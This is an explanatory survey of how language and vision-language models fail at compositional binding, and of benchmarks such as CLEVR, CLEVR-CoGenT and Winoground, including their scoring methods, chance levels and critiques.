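# Compositional reasoning failures in language and vision-language models, and the benchmarks that test for them

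## What composition asks of a model, and how it is tested

Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they combine. In AI research, the word also refers to the ability to work out what a new sentence or scene means from familiar parts. Language models and vision-language models, which process images as well as text, often recognise the parts but get the combination wrong. Researchers have built dozens of tests for this failure, but they disagree about what a low score means.

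The captions "a red cube left of a blue ball" and "a blue cube left of a red ball" contain the same eight words but describe different scenes. A program that only checks a picture for something red, something blue, a cube, a ball, and one thing to the left of another will find all five in both scenes, so it can't tell which caption belongs to which scene.

Each item on that checklist is a primitive, meaning a single object, attribute or relation. In *CREPE*, Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) call primitives "atoms" and take them from scene graphs, which record an image's objects, their attributes and the relations between them. In the graph for the first caption, "red" is attached to the cube, "blue" is attached to the ball, and "left of" links the cube to the ball. The graph for the second caption has the same items with the colours swapped. Keeping track of these attachments is called binding.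 Relations need binding too, since "a blue ball left of a red cube" uses the same words but puts the ball on the other side of the cube.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued that the neural networks of their day could not explain human thought, partly because of the problem of binding, or keeping track of which features go together. Suppose a mind stores the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as a set of features: John as agent, loving, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hating, Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would give exactly the same set. Richer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but the mind would then need roughly as many features as there are sentences. For example, ten colours, ten shapes and four spatial relations need only 24 primitive features,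 but a separate feature for every scene with two coloured shapes in one relation would take 100 × 100 × 4, or 40,000.

The same paper is the usual source for two terms used throughout the later tests, systematicity and productivity. Systematicity is the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John, whereas someone who had memorised a phrase book might well be able to say only one of the two. Productivity is the ability to understand ever longer combinations, such as "the red cube left of the blue ball, behind the green cone", and so on without a fixed limit. The paper credits the productivity argument mainly to the linguist Noam Chomsky.

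Teaching two speakers a new word can show which one combines parts and which has memorised a list. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes an example of this from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker learns the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another learns each sentence separately. They behave identically on those hundred sentences. If both then learn one sentence containing a new name, the speaker with the rule can immediately understand that name with the other nine predicates, but the memoriser cannot.

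Ma and colleagues do something similar with images. They sort test captions by whether the model's training captions contained all the combinations in them, only the separate atoms, or not even those. To test productivity, they vary the number of atoms per caption from four to twelve.

### Getting a score out of a model

Most of the image tests compare scores for how well a caption fits an image. Two kinds of model produce these scores in very different ways.

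A dual encoder consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million images with text from the internet. The image network turns a picture into a vector, i.e. a list of numbers, and the text network turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

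s(c, i) = (c · i) / (|c| |i|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. CLIP is trained on batches of N matching image-caption pairs. Training raises the cosines of the N matching pairs and lowers those of the N² − N mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, which gives over a billion mismatched pairs per batch.

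Nearly all of those false pairings are easy to reject. A picture of a red cube is compared with captions about dogs and wedding cakes, so a model can choose the right caption just by recognising the parts. A caption with its colours swapped will hardly ever appear in the same batch. This is a plausible but unproven reason for weak binding in dual encoders. CLIP's text network does process words in order, so it can give the two cube captions different vectors. One has to measure whether that difference lines up with the difference between the pictures.

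Dual encoders remain in wide use because searching with them takes little compute. As Delisle and Perona (2026) point out in *CompoSET*, a search engine can compute each vector once, store it and compare it with any later query. The drawback is that the image vector is fixed before the caption arrives.

A generative vision-language model takes an image and text together as input and assigns a probability to each possible next word of its answer. It has no built-in score for how well an image and a text match, so researchers have to extract one.

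One method is to put the caption into a question. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a picture and a caption, such as "The moon is over the cow", and asks for a yes or no on whether the picture shows what the caption describes. The score, called VQAScore, is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" as the first word of its answer, so the model doesn't have to write one. *DEPICT* (2026), a method for checking generated images against their prompts, still uses this question template unchanged for one part of its score.

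Another method is to ask how likely the model would be to write the caption itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, multiply the probability of each word given the image and the words before it:

P(t | i) = P(t₁ | i) × P(t₂ | t₁, i) × … × P(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁, i)

Scoring captions by their probability given the image can favour a caption that is likely whatever the picture shows. Lin, Chen and colleagues give the example of a photo of people posing in a kitchen, where the false caption has them cooking, as people in kitchens usually do. To use invented numbers, if the model gives "posing" a probability of two in a million with the image and one in a million without it, and "cooking" three in a million both with and without, the raw score picks "cooking". Dividing each probability with the image by the one without it gives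 2 for "posing" and 1 for "cooking", so "posing" is picked instead. Lin, Chen and colleagues make this correction adjustable by dividing by P(t)^α, where P(t) is the caption's probability without the image and α is between 0 and 1. They can estimate P(t) by showing the model images of random noise. The correction does not always help. When the false captions are garbled English, the model's tendency to give normal sentences a higher probability favours the right answer, and the correction removes that advantage.

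Likelihood also works badly for comparing two images against one caption, because some images raise or lower the probability of all text. Delisle and Perona scored the open model Qwen2-VL on 200 test items, each with two images and two captions. It chose the right caption for both images in 36.5% of items, but the right image for both captions in 0.5%. Guessing would give 25% on either task.

The remaining method is to show the model two options and ask which is right, but the answer can depend on their order. In the same experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right image 76.5% of the time when that image came first and 30.0% when it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

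### False captions, altered images and guessing

A matching test needs wrong answers that are hard to rule out. Ma and colleagues give the example of a picture of a "plant inside a yellow vase on top of a black television". If no other caption mentions a plant and a television, picking the right one shows very little about composition. So test builders write hard negatives, which are false captions that differ from the true one by a small change of meaning, such as one that replaces the plant with a man.

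*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts its small caption changes into replacements, additions and swaps. For a picture of a red cube left of a blue ball, a replacement might give "a green cube left of a blue ball", and an addition might put a cone beside the cube. A model with no binding, meaning it can't tell which colour goes with which shape, can still reject both captions because the picture contains nothing green and no cone. It needs binding to reject a swap such as "a blue cube left of a red ball". A model can therefore get a respectable average across all three kinds without binding.

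Hard negatives change only the text, but a test can also include a foil image, which differs from the original picture in the way the altered caption describes. For the cube scene, the foil image would show the two colours swapped and, ideally, nothing else changed. Testers can then check both captions against both images, a format that Winoground made standard.

Any such test is worth trying first on a blind model, which receives the captions but not the images. If the model does well, the captions must contain clues to the answer. Hsieh and colleagues found false captions in earlier tests like "olives and grapes inside a plate", which is implausible even without the image because grapes sit on plates. Caption length can also be a clue. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) audited 17 of these benchmarks in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, and point out that a language model's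 total likelihood for a caption depends on the number of words, so false captions made by adding something tend to get a lower likelihood just because they are longer.

Scores should also be compared with chance level, the score expected from random guessing. With one true caption and k false ones, chance is 1/(k + 1), so it is 50% when there is one false caption. If a test gives credit only when two separate two-way choices are both right, chance falls to ½ × ½, or 25%. For Winoground's strictest measure, the group score, it is about one in six. A guesser's actual score will vary around chance. In Hsieh and colleagues' smallest category, which has 246 items, it would fall between about 44% and 56% 95% of the time.

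A model can score at chance without guessing. Delisle and Perona broke down the results of one version of CLIP on What's Up, a test with pictures of two objects in simple arrangements. Choosing between "left of" and "right of" captions, CLIP was correct 90.7% of the time when the answer was "left of" and 11.2% of the time when it was "right of". The average is 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model gives "left of" the higher score almost regardless of the picture. It gets both images in a pair right only 4.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

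### The same problem in text

Text-only problems can test composition by requiring a model to combine steps. For example, if a red cube weighs 3 kilograms, a blue ball weighs twice as much, and a green cone weighs 4 kilograms more than the ball, how heavy is the cone? The ball weighs 6 kilograms, so the cone weighs 10. Each step is easy, but the second depends on the result of the first, and the model must associate that result with the ball, not the cube. New numbers and objects test systematicity, and longer chains of steps test productivity.

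Whether a model may write down intermediate results matters a great deal. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the standard design for language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network. A chain of thought, in which the model writes out its steps before answering, gives it more passes and a place to keep results. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about people, who can handle harder sentences with pencil and paper. They took this as a sign that memory, rather than knowledge of the language, had been the limit.

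### Two explanations for a failure

A model can fail one of these tests for two broad reasons. It may lack the structure needed to combine parts, so that it has the primitives, and perhaps some memorised combinations, but nothing that functions as a rule for combining them. Or the test may measure something other than composition, such as the effect of clues in the captions, objects too small to make out, a harsh scoring rule or a limit on answer length.

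Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what shows up on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and concludes that passing or failing a single test does not settle whether a model has the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction mostly to discount models' successes rather than their failures. In one of their cases, people had beaten language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

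Missing structure is the better explanation for a failure if the model rejects the green-cube caption but accepts the one with swapped colours, given the same pictures and equally natural captions. The case is stronger if the failure persists under a different scoring method and with ample room to write, or if scores fall on new combinations but not on familiar ones of the same length, as they would for Evans's memoriser. A failure is probably not about composition if it disappears when the question is rephrased or the model is allowed to show its working, or if people get the same items wrong. A good score from a blind model is also evidence against the test, but it mainly casts doubt on other models' successes. It explains a failure only where the clues favour the false caption, as with the cooks in the kitchen.

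Appealing to outside factors can excuse any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf accept such an excuse only if the extra demand lowers the score and is separate from the ability under test. In multi-step problems, people can reasonably disagree about whether the demand is separate. Holding on to the 6 while working out the 10 might only be a burden on memory, or it might be exactly what combining steps consists of. They would settle such disputes by examining the network's internal workings, though they warn that researchers can find information inside a network that has little effect on its answers.

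Both explanations can be true. CLIP's score of 4.9% on "left of" and "right of" is low in large part because the strict scoring rule penalizes a fixed preference more than guessing. The score would be 51% under a milder rule, but under either rule this version of CLIP barely distinguishes left from right.

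## CLEVR: questions about computer-drawn scenes that take several steps

A researcher who draws scenes by computer knows everything in them and can choose which colours and shapes appear together. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) uses this control to test visual reasoning with 100,000 images and about a million questions. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Similarly, if people mostly ask "What covers the ground?" about snowy pictures, a model can answer "snow" without using the image.

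Each picture contains three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, shiny metal or matte rubber, and one of eight colours, which makes 96 kinds. A program picks a random scene graph, and the 3D software Blender draws it. "Left", "right", "in front" and "behind" have exact geometric definitions, so there is always a definite answer to whether one object is behind another.

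Every question has a program too, made of simple operations such as filtering objects by a property, finding the objects that stand in some relation to another one, counting, and comparing. Suppose a scene has a small brown cube in front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" takes seven operations:

1. Take all three objects in the scene.
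2. Filter by shape, keeping the cylinder.
3. Check that exactly one object is left.
4. Relate: find everything behind that object, which is the large cube.
5. Filter by shape, keeping cubes. The large cube stays.
6. Check again that exactly one object is left.
7. Query its colour: brown.

The questions come from 90 templates, each with about four wordings. The generator discards questions that have no single answer or that include unnecessary detail, such as asking about "the cube to the right of the sphere" when the scene has only one cube. It also evens out the answers within each template, so a model gains little by always guessing the most common one.

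Some shortcuts remain. Both cubes in the example are brown, so a model that ignores the cylinder and reports the colour of either cube is right after four operations instead of seven. Johnson and colleagues worked out the shortest program that would give the right answer for each question and picture. On questions about an object's properties, accuracy was unrelated to the length of the full program, but it fell as the shortest sufficient program got longer. The models coped with long questions partly because many of them could be answered in fewer steps.

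### From guessing to 99.8%

The majority answer of three crowd workers was right on 92.6% of CLEVR questions. A model that saw only the question got 46.8%, and always giving the most common answer for each question type got 41.8%. Later papers report either 73.2% or 76.6% for the best early model, which used attention to focus on parts of the picture. In the original experiments, no model did better than chance at judging whether two objects had the same size, colour, shape or material, although the attention model was fairly good at naming these properties for a single object.

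Specialised models soon closed the gap. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reached 97.7% accuracy with a simple mechanism that doesn't resemble a program of steps. One network takes the question as input and produces two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map F in the network that processes the image (a feature map records where some visual pattern occurs). The image network then replaces F with γF + β. Setting γ to zero switches the feature off, and a large γ amplifies it.

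Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, reached 98.9% accuracy with a chain of twelve identical units. Each unit focuses on some words of the question, selects the matching part of the image, and updates a memory that it passes to the next unit. In one example, the model's focus moves from a green ball to the red cylinder on its left, and from there to a yellow cylinder.

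*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) built in the most structure. One network turns the picture into a list of objects with their properties and positions, another translates the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the list. The system answered 99.8% of CLEVR questions correctly. It has the strongest claim of any model from this period to be called compositional, because its rules for combining steps are written in code.

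### Exchanging the colours

The test pictures in CLEVR contain the same kinds of object as the training pictures, so even a score of 99.8% is weak evidence that a model can handle new combinations. Johnson and colleagues had made a second version, CLEVR-CoGenT (for "Compositional Generalization Test"), to test this ability. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps these two sets of colours. Spheres come in all eight colours in both conditions. A model trains only on condition A, so it sees cubes and cyan objects but never a cyan cube.

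The original attention model named the colours of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in condition A and 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on spheres hardly changed. Later, near-perfect models were also less accurate in condition B, as the following scores over all question types show. These models include one built from a separate small network for each operation and one from *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) that follows the grammatical structure of the question.

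| Model, trained on condition A | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention baseline | 80.3% | 68.7% |
| One network per operation | 96.6% | 73.7% |
| FiLM | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Dependency trees | 97.4% | 83.5% |
| Neural-symbolic | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| Neural-symbolic, shapes recognised in greyscale | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The model with the most explicit compositional structure had the largest drop in score. Yi and colleagues traced the problem to the network that recognises shapes, which had learned to rely on colour. Colour always distinguishes cubes from cylinders in condition A, so training did not correct this. When they gave greyscale pictures to a separate shape network, the score in condition B rose to 98.4% without any training examples from that condition.

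A low score in condition B does not always mean that a model lacks rules for combining parts. Here the rules worked, but the models applied them to misidentified parts. This is still a problem of composition as well as recognition, because systematicity requires a model to identify parts in new combinations, and a cube detector that fails on cyan cubes has not really learned "cube". One could also blame the test, because someone who had seen only condition A might reasonably conclude that a non-spherical object must be grey, blue, brown or yellow to count as a cube. The training data leave the meaning of "cube" open, and the models learn one that does not fit condition B.

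Perez and colleagues found that their network had partly separated colour from shape but did not make full use of that separation. To answer a question about cyan cubes, for example, they took the γ and β values for the same question about cyan spheres, added those for brown cubes, and subtracted those for brown spheres. They could do this for about a third of the questions in condition B, and accuracy on those rose from 71.5% to 80.7%. Further training on condition B raised FiLM's accuracy there to 96.9%, but lowered its accuracy in condition A from 98.3% to 80.8%.

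### Would more varied training help?

The original CoGenT experiment suggests that models handle a property better in new combinations if it varied freely during training. Metal and rubber appear with every shape and colour in condition A. When Johnson and colleagues asked about the material of cubes and cylinders, the attention model's accuracy fell only from 90% in condition A to 81% in condition B, and the weaker models' accuracy did not fall. Performance dropped much more on questions about colour, which had not varied freely during training. This evidence is weak because there are only two materials, so guessing already gives 50% accuracy.

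Yi and colleagues also trained the image part of their system on unrestricted CLEVR pictures. The system then scored 99.7% in condition B, but it had already seen cyan cubes in training. A proper test would widen the range of training combinations step by step and, at each step, test the model only on combinations left out of training.

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger controlled study of a different variable. They trained more than 5,000 vision models to label the properties of objects in six image collections, including CLEVR. They kept the number of training images and the variety of combinations fixed, and changed how closely the test objects resembled the nearest training objects.

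A model may have to recognise small blue cubes without having seen any in training. If objects vary only in size, colour and shape, and training includes large blue cubes and small blue balls, the model can use one feature for "blue cube" and another for size. If no training object shares more than one property with a small blue cube, the "blue cube" feature doesn't help, and the model must have learned all three properties separately.

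Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, and none coped with property values it had never seen. Between these extremes, accuracy mostly rose as the test combinations became more similar to familiar ones. Generalising to new combinations is therefore a matter of degree, and two studies could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model by testing combinations at different distances from the training data. Camposampiero and colleagues also designed networks that favour treating each property separately, which improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines with 16% more parameters. These experiments tested recognition and not question answering, but they are relevant here because the neural-symbolic system failed at recognition.

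### General models on CLEVR and its extensions

CoGenT is hard to apply to today's general vision-language models because their training data probably include cubes and cylinders of every colour. Researchers have instead given them CLEVR and harder tasks on the same kind of scene. In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without training them on the tasks. The harder tasks include referring expressions (finding the object that a description picks out), multi-step puzzles, and matrices modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern.

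| Model | CLEVR | Referring expressions | Puzzles | Matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.6% | 21% | 43% | 53% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.3% | 27% | 52% | 47% |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 85.0% | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| InternVL2.5-8B inside NePTune | 92.7% | 91% | 60% | 80% |

The CLEVR scores are close to those of the crowd workers, although Kamali and Kordjamshidi warn that popular tests may have leaked into the models' training data. The models scored far lower on the extensions. The scenes and annotations cannot explain all of that drop, because *NeSyCoCo* (2024), a system trained on CLEVR that also runs programs, got 100% on referring expressions and matrices and 95% on puzzles, where all five errors came from wrong annotations. However, it was given correct programs for those tests. When it had to generate the programs itself, it got 94% on referring expressions and puzzles and 74% on matrices.

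InternVL2.5-8B scored about 94.5% on yes-or-no questions about single facts in CLEVR scenes, with boxes drawn around the relevant objects. NePTune uses the model only for such small questions. A language model writes a Python program for the task, an object detector finds the candidates, and the program combines the answers, for example by taking the lower of the two probabilities for "brown and a dog". With NePTune, the score on referring expressions rose from 27% to 91%, which suggests that the model could judge single facts but could not combine them.

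That reading is too quick for referring expressions, because the detector also takes over locating the objects. InternVL2.5-8B alone found the right object 76.1% of the time in a set of photographs but only 7.0% of the time in pictures from a video game, so unfamiliar images alone can sharply reduce its accuracy. The results on the matrices support that reading better, with scores rising from 47% to 80%, and to 99% with correct programs. On the puzzles, the score reached only 65% even with correct programs. Small errors in the parts add up, so eight independent judgements that are each right 94.5% of the time will all be right only 64% of the time.

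### Seeing and solving as separate tests

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, separated the individual steps from their combination more cleanly. Each of their 33,723 CLEVR test questions requires two counts and then a sum, a difference or a comparison. They tested the same model on every question in three ways: reporting the two counts from the picture, working out the answer from the correct counts without the picture, and answering directly from the picture with no written reasoning.

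Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported both counts correctly for 56.3% of questions and solved 94.5% when given the correct counts, but answered only 37.5% correctly when asked directly. Among the 17,916 questions where it passed both partial tests, it still got 54.2% wrong when answering directly. Molmo2-O-7B got 57.7% wrong among the 7,014 questions where it passed both. Errors in perception or arithmetic are unlikely to explain these failures, since the models had done both steps correctly on the same questions. Perception was still the bigger problem for Molmo2-O-7B. It reported both counts correctly for only 20.9% of questions, and only 17.7% of its wrong direct answers were on questions where it had passed both partial tests.

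A little training fixed most of the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained only the language part of each model on questions and final answers, direct accuracy rose to 93.7% for Qwen and 87.7% for Molmo. Training the models to write the two counts before the answer raised accuracy to 95.4% and 92.0%. The models could evidently learn to combine counts without writing them first. It is unclear whether they learned a general skill, because the training and test questions came from the same generator, as they did for the near-perfect models of 2018.

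On a mixed set of chart and scene questions, the newer Qwen3.5-9B failed 14.4% of the questions whose parts it answered correctly, compared with 55.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For Qwen3.5-9B, this rate was zero on arithmetic questions, where it wrote brief calculations even when asked for a direct answer, but 75.8% on questions that required ranking three groups of objects by number.

### Combining rules instead of objects

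*CARV* (Du, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can combine changes between pictures. The model sees two before-and-after pairs. Within a pair, for example, the number of everyday items may change from one to two, or a table may turn from wood to red. The model has to combine the two sets of changes by taking all of them (union), only the shared ones (intersection), or those in the first pair but not the second (difference). It then has to describe how a new picture would look after the resulting changes.

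Three human participants made no mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.2% with a single pair and 40.4% on unions when all the starting pictures were different. Du and colleagues report the 40.4% in their abstract, but it is the model's lowest score. Its other scores on combined changes ranged from 51.6% to 67.2%. GPT-5.1 scored 81.2% with a single pair, 64.6% on unions when the starting pictures were the same, and 51.0% when they differed.

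Some decline is expected even without a special weakness in combining. If GPT-5.1 handles one pair correctly 81.2% of the time and its errors on two pairs are independent, it will handle both correctly about 66% of the time, almost exactly its score with shared starting pictures. The 51.0% is well below that, so changing the context seems to lower accuracy further. When Du and colleagues had models write out their steps, the strongest models' first mistake was usually in splitting the overall change into separate rules, before they had to combine anything. Several small open models scored under 5% with a single pair, so their low scores on two pairs don't measure composition.

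### Control and realism

Computer-drawn scenes made the most informative result here possible, because swapping the colours of two shapes and changing nothing else is easy in Blender and close to impossible in a collection of photographs. The drawback is that the scenes are very limited. *VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey, criticizes such images for lacking the lighting, variety of objects and ambiguity of real ones, and says the questions are not ones actual users would want to ask. Johnson and colleagues had said much the same themselves, and warned that a hand-built program could do well on CLEVR and be useless elsewhere.

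Scores can fall sharply when only the language of the questions changes. CLEVR-Humans keeps the CLEVR pictures but uses questions written by people, such as which object is the colour of grass. Hudson and Manning's model fell from 98.9% to 57.4%, then rose to 81.5% after training on some of these questions. NeSyCoCo got 56.1%. The three general models that Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested got between 80.0% and 86.0% with no special training, so broad training helps with unfamiliar wording, though these results don't show whether it helps with unfamiliar combinations.

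Models have trouble counting objects, both in CLEVR's scenes and in other pictures. Counting was InternVL2.5-8B's worst category on CLEVR, at 74.6%, against 98.3% for naming a property. On *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions that students found easy, no model scored above 60% on counting things in pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score on image questions, at 66.9%. However, the students had picked questions that chatbots got wrong in October 2025, which partly explains the low scores, and only about 43 of the 235 questions involve reading a picture.

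## Winoground: two images, two captions, the same words

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a language test whose sentences come in near-identical pairs. Each item has two photos and two captions. The captions use the same words in a different order, as in "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Four specialists in language and vision research made the items by hand, using stock photographs, whereas CLEVR's scenes and questions come from a program.

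The specialists wrote the captions and looked for suitable photos on Getty Images, so the two photos in an item usually differ in much more than the captions do. The 400 items contain 800 captions and 800 photos. In 141 items, the captions swap objects, like the mug and the grass. Another 233 swap what Thrush and colleagues call relations, which include adjectives, verbs and prepositions. For example, the taller person hugs the shorter person in one caption, and the shorter person hugs the taller person in the other. The remaining 26 combine both kinds of swap or change a word's part of speech, as when "fire truck" becomes "truck fire".

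### Scoring an item

The model gives a score to each of the four combinations of photo and caption. Here is an item with invented scores:

| | Photo: mug in grass | Photo: grass in mug |
|---|---|---|
| "there is a mug in some grass" | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| "there is some grass in a mug" | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The text score requires the right caption for both photos, so the comparison is within each column. The model passes, because 0.31 is higher than 0.29 and 0.34 is higher than 0.33. The image score requires the right photo for both captions, so the comparison is within each row. The model fails, because it gives the first caption 0.33 with the wrong photo and only 0.31 with the right one. The group score requires passing both, so the model fails that too. A model's final score on each measure is the percentage of items it passes, with no partial credit.

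A guesser passes the text score and the image score 25% of the time each. The comparisons behind the group score share the same four numbers, so they are not independent and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. A model passes the group score exactly when the two correct combinations have the two highest scores. Delisle and Perona work out that four random scores can fall in 24 orders, four of which put the correct combinations on top, so chance is 4/24, or 16.7%. This assumes that the model produces graded scores. If it makes four separate two-way choices instead, a guesser gets all of them right only 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%.

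### People and the first models

Thrush and colleagues tested 19 versions of 12 models. These are some of the results:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| VinVL | 37.75% | 17.75% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.25% | 20.5% | 14.25% |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| VisualBERT | 15.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |

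No model reached chance on the image or group score, although VinVL's group score was not clearly below chance (95% confidence interval: 6.65% to 22.35%). Some models beat chance on the text score, but none came near the human score.

Scores far below chance suggest a fixed preference for one photo or caption, like CLIP's preference for "left of" captions on What's Up. In the invented example, the photo of grass in a mug gets the higher score with either caption. Some real items pair two photos from the same series, usually with the same people and a similar background. Most models got a group score of zero on these items, while people got 91.3%. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the models can't distinguish such photos well enough and fall back on a fixed preference.

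The models also did worse on captions with two main predicates than on captions with one. CLIP's group score was 10.27% on captions with one, such as "water is in a bottle", and 1.85% on captions with two, such as "left is blue and right is red". The human score rose from 82.53% to 93.52%. CLIP did best on the 26 mixed items, which have some of the shortest and least compositional captions. Its text score on those items was 80.77%, slightly above the human score.

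The human figures come from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short qualifying test. They saw one photo with one caption and answered yes or no to whether the caption matched. At least ten workers judged each of the 1,600 combinations, and the share of yes answers was the combination's score.

This method can underestimate human performance. One item shows a child looking at someone through a magnifying glass and a child looking at someone while holding it at their side. All ten workers reasonably accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photos, but this produces a tie, which counts as a failure. Thrush and colleagues expect people would do much better if they saw both photos and both captions together.

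The 85.5% human score, however, comes from pooling workers' answers. If nine workers in ten accept the right caption and eight in ten accept the wrong one, the group still prefers the right caption and can pass, even though most of its members accepted both. A single person answering yes or no would have to judge all four image-caption pairs correctly. It's therefore unclear how a typical individual would score, and "human level" on Winoground is a loose standard.

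### What else the items demand

Some items are hard for reasons other than composition. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, went through all 400 and devised six tags for what makes an item unusually easy or difficult:

| Tag | Items | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NonCompositional | 30 | The swap changes what the words refer to | The idiom "fishing for compliments" |
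| AmbiguouslyCorrect | 46 | A caption fits both photos, or neither quite | A case like the magnifying glass |
| VisuallyDifficult | 38 | The deciding detail is small, blurred or hidden | A person's eye colour |
| UnusualImage | 56 | A photo is unrealistic or very odd | A photo in the item about a banana split |
| UnusualText | 50 | A caption is awkward or ungrammatical | "the water rests below the sail", for a boat |
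| ComplexReasoning | 78 | The item takes inference or outside knowledge | Reading the French words for hot and cold |

Some items have several tags, and 171 have none. Those 171 are the fairest test of composition.

CLIP beat chance on all three measures only for the NonCompositional items. This fits the idea that it recognises parts without combining them, because the two captions in these items refer to different things, and recognising those things may be enough. On the VisuallyDifficult items, its image and group scores were zero. Models like CLIP shrink pictures before processing them, which may have removed the detail needed to tell the images apart. But CLIP also did poorly on the 171 untagged items, where Diwan and colleagues had found no such problem.

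One of several attempts to make the task easier was a retrieval test, in which each model ranked all 800 photos for every caption and all 800 captions for every photo. A model can put the right photo in its top ten without being able to distinguish it from the other photo in its pair. CLIP ranked the right photo in its top ten for 81.3% of captions, UNITER for 55.3%, and LXMERT, which was trained on only about 180,000 different images, for 26.5%. LXMERT's group score on Winoground is therefore weak evidence about its grasp of composition, since it often can't find a photo of the right subject. CLIP usually can, so its low score needs another explanation.

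The models may also do poorly because they score one combination at a time and never compare two candidates. Diwan and colleagues tested this by training small networks, known as probes, to make the comparison. Each probe received the vectors that LXMERT or UNITER had produced for two combinations and picked the better match. After training on 300 items, the probes got between 48.5% and 59.5% right on the other 100, where guessing gives 50%. Control probes, trained with half the labels flipped, got between 42.2% and 58.5%. The vectors may not contain the answer, or the probes may have been unable to extract it from so few examples.

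The last possibility was that captions made of the same words are too similar for the models to distinguish. Diwan and colleagues used software to reword each caption in up to 22 ways. "A human viewing a cat on a screen", for example, became "a person who looks at a cat on a screen". They then checked whether a linear boundary could separate a model's internal vectors for all the rewordings of one caption from those for the other caption in the pair. It could in 81.3% of cases for LXMERT and 84.7% for UNITER, compared with 10.9% and 19.0% when they grouped the rewordings at random.

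The rewordings hardly improved matching. When Diwan and colleagues included them in the score for each photo, UNITER's group score rose from 7.25% to 8.25%, LXMERT's from 2.75% to 3.25%, and CLIP's from 9.5% to 9.75%. Even these gains are overstated, because the researchers tried several weights for the rewordings and kept the one that gave the best group score on the same items.

### Language, vision or the link between them

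Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is probably in joining text to image, more than in understanding the language. Their argument is partly by elimination, since LXMERT and UNITER represent the two captions differently but can't use the difference to choose a photo. Some direct evidence comes from a second kind of probe, which had to recognise which caption a rewording came from, on items it had not trained on. For LXMERT, the probe's accuracy rose through the early layers and began to fall at layer nine, where the network starts mixing image information into the text. For UNITER, it fell in the last two layers.

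The argument is weaker for CLIP. A linear boundary separated its rewordings only 3.5% of the time, although a more flexible probe beat chance by about ten points. The rewordings were also rough, and some changed the meaning, including one that turned the cat on the screen into a lion. More importantly, Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no equivalent tests on the image side. The models scored zero on photos from the same series, which suggests that poor vision is part of the problem, so "joining" may be too narrow a diagnosis.

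Diwan and colleagues still regard the failure as real, and I think the evidence supports them, at least for CLIP, which can find the right subject and does well when no composition is needed but fails on ordinary items. But their audit changes what a Winoground score means, because more than half the items involve some complication. They recommend reporting results for each tag separately.

### The rise of generative models

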